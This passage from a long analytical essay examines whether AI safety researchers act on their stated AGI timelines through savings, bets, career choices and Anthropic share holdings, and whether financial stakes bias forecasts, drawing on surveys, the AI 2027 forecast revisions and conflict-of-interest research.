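Holding AI shares is harder to interpret, because optimists may buy them for profit and pessimists as insurance, and neither group needs to expect AGI soon. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes investors who buy AI shares because they fear that AI will take away their income, and hope the shares will make up for it. Chen states that AI agents generated everything in the paper except the preface.

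Whether people decide to have children depends more on the kind of life they expect a child to have than on exactly when they expect AGI. A couple who expect a catastrophe in 2045 may hesitate as much as a couple who expect one in 2030, while a couple who expect AGI to cure diseases in 2030 may be keener than either.

| Behaviour | Does it separate short from long timelines? | Does it separate optimism from pessimism? |
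|---|---|---|
| Saving little or nothing | Weakly, because short timelines can also justify saving more | Weakly, because both extinction and abundance make savings less useful |
| Borrowing heavily for many years | Partly, if the borrower expects money to lose its use soon | No, for the same reason |
| Betting on extinction, with the sceptic paying first | Only among people who expect AGI to be catastrophic | Mostly, though someone expecting abundance might also accept |
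| Betting on an AI milestone before AGI | Yes, if both sides agree how to judge it | No |
| Holding AI shares | Weakly, because ordinary profits are reason enough | No, because they can be a hope or a form of insurance |
| Having children | Hardly | Partly, but most people have other reasons |
| Starting or continuing long study | Yes, better than saving does, though usefulness and enjoyment also matter | No, because a degree loses value either way |

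## Do AI safety researchers act on the timelines they state?

Some AI safety researchers who think AI will probably kill everyone have stopped saving for retirement, while others with the same view contribute as much as they can. Most of the evidence on how people in the field act on their forecasts comes from interviews, forum threads and a few public bets, and none of it comes from a representative survey of AI safety workers.

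### Retirement savings

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is the best-known example of a researcher acting on his stated timeline. In 2025 he told The Atlantic that he had given up saving for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around" (Tangermann, *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*). He said much the same on a podcast in October 2026. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity has, more likely than not, less than ten years left.

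His behaviour fits that forecast, but he stopped paying into his 401(k) retirement account about a decade ago, when surveyed experts still expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. He had opened the account at Google, which he left in 2014, and people can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. He would have needed a new account to keep saving, and at first he may not have got round to opening one. We therefore can't infer from his lack of saving when his timelines became short, or whether they ever changed.

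Tangermann writes that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also told The Atlantic that he expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired, but doesn't quote him. Two years earlier, Hendrycks gave a different reason for not using his 401(k) in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He said he wanted money he could get at easily if AI led to an armed conflict or some other disaster, which suggests he expected to be alive to spend it.

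In November 2026 Business Insider described how six AI safety experts manage their money. The table draws on two summaries of that report, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Ημέρα's Greek-language *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026).

| Person | Stated risk from AI | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
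| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Doesn't save |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly 2 to 20 years from now | Plans much as he would anyway |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% in the next few years | Saves more because of AI |
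| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Hasn't changed his plans |

The two people who seem most worried about the next ten years are also the two who spend no time on retirement planning. If plans had nothing to do with forecasts, this would happen by chance one time in fifteen. But people who spend no time on retirement planning may still be saving. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) lists Krueger as a professor at the University of Montreal and the head of Evitable, and university jobs usually come with a pension.

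Yampolskiy and Soares also fit the pattern less well than they seem to. If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years implies a 99.9% chance within a hundred. The two men may therefore hold nearly the same view, yet one pays the maximum into his retirement savings and the other pays nothing. Under either forecast, the chance of reaching a retirement thirty years away is about one in eight. At those odds, the person in the earlier example, who would save a fifth of their pay if they were sure of needing it, should save about 3%.

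Yampolskiy says he would rather not be poor in the 0.1% of cases where humanity survives. He also says he is comfortably off, so the contributions cost him little. His forecast may put less of the danger in the next thirty years than a constant risk would, and Soares may have other assets to live on. Without knowing this, we can't say either is acting inconsistently.

Gleave saves more because he fears that superintelligent AI will take people's jobs. He has put a large part of his portfolio into companies that supply AI developers, such as the data-centre operator CoreWeave and the memory-chip maker Micron, and keeps about half in global index funds. He says that if AI matters less than he expects, he'll lose money but will have many working years to earn it back. This is one of the clearest cases of someone acting on a forecast about AI, but anyone who assumed that believers stop saving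 would have taken it as evidence that he wasn't acting on his.

The only report about a whole workplace is second-hand. At a party in London in 2022, an alignment researcher said that nobody where he worked took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The guest who wrote this down warned that his memory was so-so. Even if the story is accurate, the staff still had pensions, which is roughly what we'd expect of people who think they probably won't need the money but aren't sure.

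Two people who replied to his account were still paying into their pensions, and another regretted every contribution after seeing a new Google model. In another discussion, someone said their timelines had shortened by about twenty years in a few months. They were still saving, but were spending more freely on quality of life, throwing more parties and donating only to work on existential risk. They compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis and had sought counselling.

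A LessWrong thread from around 2022, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, has similar answers. One person who had lived very frugally in order to retire early had begun to spend the money. Another kept a broad index fund in case humanity survives but gets little or no basic income. A third had planned to earn enough to retire early and then work on AI safety. Shorter timelines made them consider skipping the first step, but they kept to the plan because having no savings would make them anxious. This is the thread's clearest mismatch between stated timelines and actions, since the plan postpones the safety work until it may be too late.

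College savings are a better test than pensions, for the same reason that long degrees are. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon told Marketplace in 2023 that they weren't saving for their children, then aged 8 and 6, to go to college. They had booked an extra, very expensive holiday instead. A US college savings plan has tax advantages only if the family spends the money on education, so parents lose little by skipping it if AI makes degrees pointless. The Korineks' decision implies that they expected degrees to become pointless within about ten years.

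### Bets on the end of the world

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. For anyone who takes money now and promises to repay double after *n* years, the bet breaks even when the chance of extinction is

1 − (1 + *r*)^*n* / 2,

where *r* is the yearly return, after inflation, that the money could earn elsewhere. With *r* at 4%, the break-even chance for Yudkowsky was about 17%. So his acceptance tells us only that he put the risk above 17%, and not even that if he would otherwise have borrowed at more than 5.5% after inflation. The stake was also small enough that he could have accepted it for fun.

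As one commenter pointed out, Caplan gains prestige from the bet if the world survives, while Yudkowsky can't gain any if it doesn't. Yudkowsky therefore risked more than money, which makes his acceptance slightly better evidence of sincerity than the $100 alone would be.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan complained that nobody else had tried to bet with him on these terms, although Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples". Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, then accepted $250 from Caplan and promised to repay $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030.

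Colbourn has also made a much larger bet. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, who put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn or his heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if any of them is alive at the end of 2027. Few people would accept these terms for entertainment, because the debt doubles in less than four years, which makes the break-even chance of extinction about 42%.

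The bet still isn't a clean measure of Colbourn's forecast. The money went to a campaign he wanted to support, and he may have thought it would do more good in 2024 than later. If a euro given to PauseAI in 2024 did twice as much good as one given in 2028, and he had no cheaper way of raising it, he would break even with no risk of extinction. He also wanted publicity, and wrote in the discussion of the bet that a smaller amount wouldn't have had the same impact and that he had offered to go up to $250,000. A campaigner who wants publicity could accept worse odds than his beliefs justify, although €20,000 is a lot to pay for it if he expects to survive and owe the money.

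Only two people took the pessimistic side of these three bets, and Colbourn made two of the bets. Other believers had good reasons to refuse (see the previous section), so the small number of bets doesn't show that they were insincere.

### Bets on what AI does first

People who bet on economic growth can collect if they win. In August 2026 William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. At these stakes, his side would make money on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

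This commits them to a real possibility of fast change, but not to AGI within a few years. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and brings such growth at once, anyone whose median arrival date is less than about 23 years away should take MacAskill's side. But someone who expects AGI in 2030 and thinks regulation or slow construction will hold back growth should refuse. MacAskill staked $10,000, while Ho, a sceptic, staked $200,000, the largest sum.

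Karnofsky has a longer bet with Caplan, who writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is undecided about whether the change will be good or bad. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan accepts by the end of 2044 that such a change has plausibly happened. Because the deadline is so late, the bet would suit someone whose median estimate for transformative AI is 2040 almost as well as it suits Karnofsky, who currently thinks it will more likely than not arrive by about 2031.

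Practical details can also deter people with short timelines from betting. One forum commenter considered a bet that a forecasting website would settle. The commenter noted that the side expecting early AGI would lose if the site closed or reworded the question before the bet was settled, even if AI could by then automate everything.

### Anthropic's share sale

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that the share sale described earlier would value Anthropic at $350 billion or more. When the sale ended in April, investors had bought less than they wanted because many employees kept their shares.

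An employee who expected AGI to make Anthropic far more valuable would have kept their shares, but so would one who had no opinion about AGI and had seen how fast revenue was growing. By 15 April, investors were offering to invest at a valuation of about $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported offers at a valuation above $900 billion. At that valuation, a holding worth $1 million in the February sale would have been worth well over $2 million. Other employees may simply have been waiting for the company to list on the stock market, when they could sell to anyone.

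Even someone who thought AGI would soon make the shares worthless might have had reason to wait. An employee with a two-year median would have seen about a 23% chance of AGI arriving in the nine months between the start of February and the listing. Waiting was worth it if the employee expected the price to rise by more than about 30% in that time, and it rose much more. So a refusal to sell is consistent with short timelines, long timelines or no view on timelines. It is evidence only against the idea that many of the staff expected a catastrophe within months.

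### What organisations plan for

Coefficient Giving is funding three years of work at Epoch AI and two at Redwood Research. A three-year grant looks odd coming from a funder that thinks AGI may be very near. If the median forecast for AGI is five years away, there is about a 34% chance that it arrives before the Epoch AI grant ends and a 24% chance that it arrives before the Redwood Research grant ends.

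The length of these grants is little evidence of the funder's or the recipient's timelines. A funder loses little on a long grant if AGI comes early, because the work done before then still counts and the funder may not have paid out the rest. Long grants also help organisations recruit people who wouldn't leave a company for a six-month contract, so Epoch and Redwood could accept the money whatever timelines they expected.

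An organisation takes a bigger risk when it gives up something that would be valuable if AGI came late. MIRI spent years on technical research into making advanced AI behave as intended. In 2025 Soares said that "we've run out of time" to develop good enough technical safeguards, and that he was now much more focused on raising awareness than on research (Wong, 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). If AGI is thirty years away, he has shifted away from research that might have had time to succeed.

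The change fits Soares's stated timeline, but it would also make sense if he thought the research was too hard to finish on any schedule. Among other things, he wrote a book with Yudkowsky instead. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years, with the risk spread evenly, would give it about a 71% chance of surviving the first five, so writing a book is compatible with Soares's forecast.

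Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours hedge more. Their grants and career advice, described earlier, roughly match the calculated best choices for someone who thinks AGI may come soon but isn't sure.

### People who changed careers

Joshua Clymer left Columbia University in the autumn of 2022, partway through a degree in mathematics and computer science. He told Marketplace the following spring that he probably wouldn't go back. He thought there was a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to work on AI safety while he could still help and, as Marketplace put it, "while the job still exists". A colleague at the Center for AI Safety had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so quickly.

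If Clymer's "very high" chance of AGI within two decades means 90%, and the chance is the same every year, his median was only about six years away. Finishing his degree would have taken two more years. If he did no useful work in that time, the study would have had to raise his later output by about 26% to be worthwhile. He doubted that it would, which is understandable because he already had a place at a safety organisation. He had also left on a gap year, which was less risky than dropping out.

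Others had more than one reason for leaving. In 2021 a doctoral student in machine learning at a London university told an acquaintance that he thought AI was going to kill him, and that he felt lonely and a bit crazy because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later he had quit and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. He might have stayed, even with the same timeline, if his lab had been more sympathetic to his concerns.

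A particle physicist on the LessWrong thread was moving into alignment research for altruistic reasons and because they didn't want themselves and their friends to die. Another person changed careers after reading *AI 2027*, but thought that dangerous AI could arrive anywhere from 5 to 25 years later. Both were acting on a belief that AI is dangerous, but they might have made the same move if they had expected dangerous AI ten years later. Their career changes are therefore weaker evidence that they were acting on a particular timeline.

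In the same thread, a doctor in India said they had ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years. They thought they would more likely than not be dead by their forties, yet they were saving money, planning to emigrate and hoping to have children. They said they could do little about a sudden takeover, so they were preparing for the less likely case in which AI causes years of unemployment first. A person can reasonably plan their life around a scenario they don't expect if it's the only one in which their choices matter.

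Examples of people giving up secure posts are harder to interpret. Krueger says that because of AI he passed up enormous financial incentives to work in industry and decided not to have children, but he appears to have kept his professorship. Another professor mentioned on a forum that he had just given up tenure at 51, but he did not say there whether AGI's expected date influenced the decision.

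Staying in a job doesn't show that researchers disbelieve their stated timelines either. When Jacob Coxon told Soares he was about to resign from Anthropic, Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead, according to Gioino. Soares thinks extinction within ten years is more likely than not, but still thought a worried employee might do more good by staying. He later said he was glad Coxon had ignored him.

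### How typical are these people?

The same few people appear repeatedly in press coverage. Tangermann's headline about "AI experts" who no longer save is based on Soares and Hendrycks, and Soares is also one of Business Insider's six. Reporters have good reason to look for people who have stopped saving, because a researcher with an ordinary pension is less newsworthy. Forum threads that ask how timelines have changed people's lives have a similar problem, since people whose lives haven't changed are less likely to answer. Many of those who answer, including the Indian doctor, don't work in AI safety.

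We also don't know how many of these people would have behaved the same way without worrying about AI. In one discussion, a commenter argued that anyone who quits a job and forgoes a pension must be very confident of short timelines. Another replied that they had left Google for a cryptocurrency startup even though they thought cryptocurrency had less than a 20% chance of booming, and that they had deliberately saved nothing for retirement in their early twenties. Neither choice had felt very risky, because a young programmer can easily find another job. The first commenter agreed. A 25-year-old safety researcher with no pension may therefore be taking a smaller risk than it seems, and may not differ much from other programmers of the same age.

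A useful survey would compare a random sample of AI safety workers with similar programmers outside the field on their timelines, their estimates of how AGI would affect the value of money, and how much they save. Until someone runs one, the cases can show that some people make real sacrifices to act on their forecasts, as Colbourn and Clymer did, but not how common this is. The cases also give little reason to suspect that people who keep saving are insincere, since Yampolskiy, Mowshowitz and Gleave all save for reasons that follow from their stated beliefs.

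## Is there evidence that money and jobs shift timeline beliefs, and what could limit the effect?

If money and jobs drive beliefs about AGI timelines, people who know the same things but have different stakes should predict different dates, and they should be slow to accept evidence that threatens their income or career. People with very different stakes should change their predictions in the same direction after new evidence if their beliefs are driven by evidence instead.

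A researcher's forecast can respond to evidence and still be biased by her salary. Suppose good evidence points to 2040, but her salary leads her to say 2037. When new evidence points to 2035, she says 2032. She has revised her forecast by as much as an unbiased person would, but it is still three years too early. Forecast revisions can therefore show whether people resist unwelcome evidence, but they can't reveal a bias that stays the same size. To find that bias, we have to compare people with different stakes, who usually differ in other ways too.

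### Surveys of people with different stakes

Most of the AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey have careers that make more sense if AGI is near. The table compares them with the Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts and superforecasters, and with the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Who answered, and when | What AI must be able to do | Median year |
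|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | Beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
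| Other researchers in the same survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The safety leaders expect AGI 14 to 17 years sooner than the institute's two groups, as we'd expect if their jobs influenced them. The definitions don't obviously explain the gap, because the leaders' definition includes physical work, and one leader would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. But wording can also change forecasts a lot. When AI Impacts asked some researchers about "tasks" and others about "occupations", the two groups' medians were 69 years apart.

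Selection is a simpler explanation, as with the AGI researchers in AI Impacts' older comparison. The leaders were attending an invitation-only event on existential risk, and one commenter thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field.

The forecasts from the institute's two groups show little sign of bias among people with careers in AI. Excitement about AI is presumably good for the experts' careers, but their median forecast is three years later than the superforecasters'.

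Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with different jobs. They rated the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.9, people in industry 2.9 and academics 3.2. The gap between industry and academia could easily be due to chance, since only 18 people from industry took part and individual answers varied a lot. If working in industry made people expect AGI much sooner, the gap should probably have been larger, though many AI engineers own no shares in a frontier company.

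The safety researchers stand out, but there were only about ten, mostly from one fellowship, and they also knew more about AI safety. Among all the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People learn such ideas by working in AI safety, or go into AI safety because they have learned them, so a survey like this can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the knowledge.

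Field's survey counts against simple wishful thinking. Three quarters of the safety researchers wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", while 36% of the industry group wanted it as fast as possible. If people believed what they wished, the industry group should have expected AGI sooner than the safety researchers did, but it didn't. If a motive shortens safety researchers' timelines, it would have to be something other than wanting AGI soon, such as wanting their work to matter.

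### How the *AI 2027* forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is an unusually full record of how two *AI 2027* forecasters revised their views. It gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median timeline forecasts back to 2018 and Eli Lifland's back to 2021.

Kokotajlo made his largest changes before he worked at an AI company. His median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 that November, though the 2030 date was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. His median fell from 2029 to 2027 in 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. He gained shares and inside knowledge at the same time, so either could explain the change. He resigned in April 2024 expecting to lose the shares, yet his median was still 2027 the following January. If the shares had been keeping his date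 early, it should have moved later, unless he had grown used to it.

The job did affect what he published. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI limited how far he could speculate in public, and his promised sequel, covering 2027 and beyond, didn't appear until he had left.

Lifland's record shows a risk in correcting for other people's motives. His median in 2021 was 2060, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards short timelines or selected for having them. A year later he decided he had badly underestimated progress and moved to 2050. By early 2024 he was at 2038, and that summer he moved to 2035, at least partly because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". This kind of social influence could spread through an office, though the people he listened to may have had good arguments.

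Since *AI 2027* came out, both have moved their AGI timelines later and then earlier again. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | (Publication of *AI 2027*) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt (Kokotajlo); corrections to their model and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down (Lifland) |
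| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Roughly 2028 | Roughly 2028 | Evidence from inside Anthropic |

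(The November entries are approximate. The forecasters gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.)

The forecast changes in 2025 were awkward for people whose best-known work had 2027 in its title. Several newspapers reported that the forecasters were delaying the end of the world, and some stories exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new median. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group started writing and was already 2028 at publication, but they kept the title because rewriting a nearly finished scenario would have been a lot of work.

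Moving a date later also has a benefit, because it postpones the day when events can prove the forecast wrong. But Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts before 2027 had passed, and they gave reasons that other people could check. Lifland's July revision came after an outside critic found mistakes in the model, and the project offered the critic $500 for finding them. In that exchange, Lifland was reluctant to add a prominent warning that the model relied on judgement, because he thought some readers would then dismiss the model. He wondered whether this reluctance was motivated reasoning.

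The April 2026 revision was based partly on measurements and partly on judgement. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new data led Kokotajlo to believe that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of how long those tasks would have to be before a company could do without its programmers, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for AI replacing the programmers moved by about eighteen months, so roughly a third of the move could come from his impression of that model.

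In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that from then on they would forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. They hadn't been clear before about whether they were assuming this. Some of the difference between their recent and older dates may therefore come from leaving out futures in which governments or companies intervene.

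### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The November revision suits the forecasters best, so it deserves the closest look. It followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

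In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now think an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

This revision makes their title more credible, and the same post argues for an urgent pause in frontier AI development, which an early date makes more persuasive. But the evidence came from another organisation, and it surprised people there as well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

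How surprising the finding is depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is what Greenblatt expected. The forecasters haven't worked out why their model failed. For now they have discarded the simulated futures that don't match METR's estimate, which leaves a median date of February 2027 for the AI researcher. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

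Other people changed their minds at about the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. A podcaster, a donor-funded forecaster and a technical researcher have different financial interests, so their shared shift is some evidence that money doesn't explain it. That evidence is weaker because most of them were responding to the same METR report and many of them know each other.

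It is harder to tell whether money influenced the timelines of AI company staff. In 2025, independent forecasters moved their dates later while some company researchers kept their early ones, and by April the AI Futures Project described those researchers as "doubling down". Anthropic was predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at only about 6%. Staff who owned shares may have been ignoring bad news, but they may instead have had better evidence. METR's estimate of faster progress relies partly on unreleased models that company staff could see and outsiders couldn't.

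Mowshowitz thinks that people who revised their timelines because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about their internal progress. He doesn't go as far as the companies' most optimistic claims, and gives AI less than a 50% chance of replacing the human researchers in 2027. But he thinks many people discounted what the companies said too heavily, as Lifland had done with the AI safety field in 2021.

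### How large the effect is in medicine and finance

Medical researchers have measured how study results vary with who funds them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

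The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks and were better at concealing which patients received which treatment. The bias seems to come from choices those checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against and which results to publish. A forecasting group could make similar choices, for example by reporting the measures on which AI is improving fastest.

The 27% figure can't be applied to AGI timelines. A manufacturer pays for a particular trial and knows which result it wants, while an AI safety donor usually funds a team whose forecasts may be a small part of its work. Manufacturers may also sponsor trials of drugs they already have reason to think are good.

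Stock analysts are a closer comparison because their careers depend on the predictions they make. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003) that, among analysts whose earnings forecasts were equally accurate, the most optimistic were about 90% more likely to move to a more prestigious firm. Rewarding optimists in this way could make a profession more optimistic even if no one in it changed their mind.

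But the firms that employ stock analysts earn money when people trade shares or companies issue them, and optimism helps with both. AI safety nonprofits don't earn money this way, so the effect could be smaller in AI. It could also be larger, because a company's earnings show within a year or so whether an analyst was right, while someone who wrongly forecasts AGI in 2040 may face no consequences for the rest of their career.

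Research on financial analysts also suggests a way to tell sincere optimism from salesmanship. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2014) compared analysts' recommendations to buy or sell, which small investors tend to follow, with their earnings forecasts, which matter more to professionals. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, but many analysts with a conflict of interest made optimistic recommendations and less optimistic forecasts. One could compare an AI company's public dates with its private plans in the same way. If its leaders predict AGI in 2028 but budget internally for hiring thousands more programmers in 2030, they probably don't believe the public date.

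### Two studies that could help settle it

The first study would use luck in the timing of share grants. Investors valued Anthropic at about $350 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by the start of June. Suppose the company fixed each grant in dollars at the latest valuation. Ignoring dilution, a $4 million grant would have been worth about $15 million at the end of the first day of trading for someone hired in February, and about $5.4 million for someone hired in June. The two might do the same job and know nearly the same things. Researchers could ask February and June hires for their timelines in confidence. If shares shorten timelines, the February group should give earlier dates.

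The researchers could survey employees again after most of the lock-up ends in May 2027. They should compare employees by how much they were allowed to sell, not by whether they sold, because those who lose faith in AGI may sell first. If individual timelines typically shift by about a year between the two surveys, around 125 employees would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a half-year difference between those allowed to sell more and those allowed to sell less.

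This design tests for changes in belief. A second study could test for changes in what people say. AI safety researchers would be randomly assigned to give their timelines anonymously or in a signed forecast that goes to a major funder. If people adjust their answers to please the funder, the signed forecasts should be closer to its view than the anonymous ones. The study wouldn't detect bias in people's sincere beliefs, since they would give the same date either way.

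It would also need more people than the February survey of leaders had. The middle half of the leaders' dates ran from 2031 to 2036. With that much variation, the study would need about 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting a one-year difference. With only the 59 leaders, the difference would have to be at least about 2.7 years for the same chance of detection. Nobody seems to have run either study.

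### Grant applications and independent funders

If a funder hides its forecast from applicants, as one Open Philanthropy employee tried to do, they are left to guess it. A funder would do better to ask how useful a project would be if AGI arrived in 2029, 2035 or 2045, and then apply its own probabilities. The applicant's forecast would not affect the decision, so they would gain nothing by claiming to expect AGI in 2029. They could still exaggerate how useful the project would be, but a grantmaker can check that against the plan more easily than it can check a date for AGI.

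More funders should limit the effect if they make decisions independently. Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found evidence for this in *Competition and Bias* (2010). When brokerage firms merged, they often dismissed one of two analysts who covered the same company. The remaining forecasts for that company became more optimistic, especially if few analysts had covered it before the merger. By analogy, a second or third large funder of AI safety should matter much more than a tenth.

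One adviser to large donors would rather have two funders the size of Coefficient Giving than one twice as big, but acknowledges that new funders might hire from the same small group of people and end up with the same views. More funders also make it more likely that someone backs a harmful project. If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the project, there is a 41% chance that at least one does. This risk is serious when the project could do lasting damage, but matters much less for groups that publish forecasts, since other groups can publish their objections.

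### Access to the companies

METR's refusal of donations from AI company executives removes one obvious source of pressure, but its best evidence depends on the companies' cooperation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that companies let METR test their models voluntarily, and that critical findings could put future access at risk. (The essay is unreliable on totals. It puts everything Coefficient Giving has granted since 2011, for all causes, below what it committed to AI safety in 2025 alone. The point about access doesn't depend on those figures.)

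The November assessment shows how far a good agreement can help. Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings relied on the missing material. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

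That may be a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the redacted evidence would change their minds. The assessment also came out two weeks before Anthropic listed on the stock market, when a finding of rapid progress could have pleased investors. If a second evaluator with different donors had access to the same unredacted evidence, it could check METR's conclusions without showing the evidence to Anthropic's rivals.

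### Disclosure, recusal and scoring

Researchers could disclose their shares alongside their forecasts, but readers may not know how to adjust for them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely and who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers suggested about $20 on average when participants didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

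It is even harder to adjust AGI timelines correctly. A reader who learns that a forecaster owns $4 million in shares still doesn't know how many years to add to the forecast, or whether to add any. Disclosure would be more useful to researchers, who could compare the forecasts of hundreds of people with and without shares.

Recusal, where someone with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision, suits grant panels and safety ratings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board who comments on its methods. SaferAI has ranked Anthropic first but has also lowered its score several times, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. Still, SaferAI would lose little if the researcher stayed out of discussions that affect Anthropic's rating. For timelines, recusal would lose too much information,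 because the people with shares are often the ones who have seen the newest models. It would be better to collect their forecasts and publish them separately.

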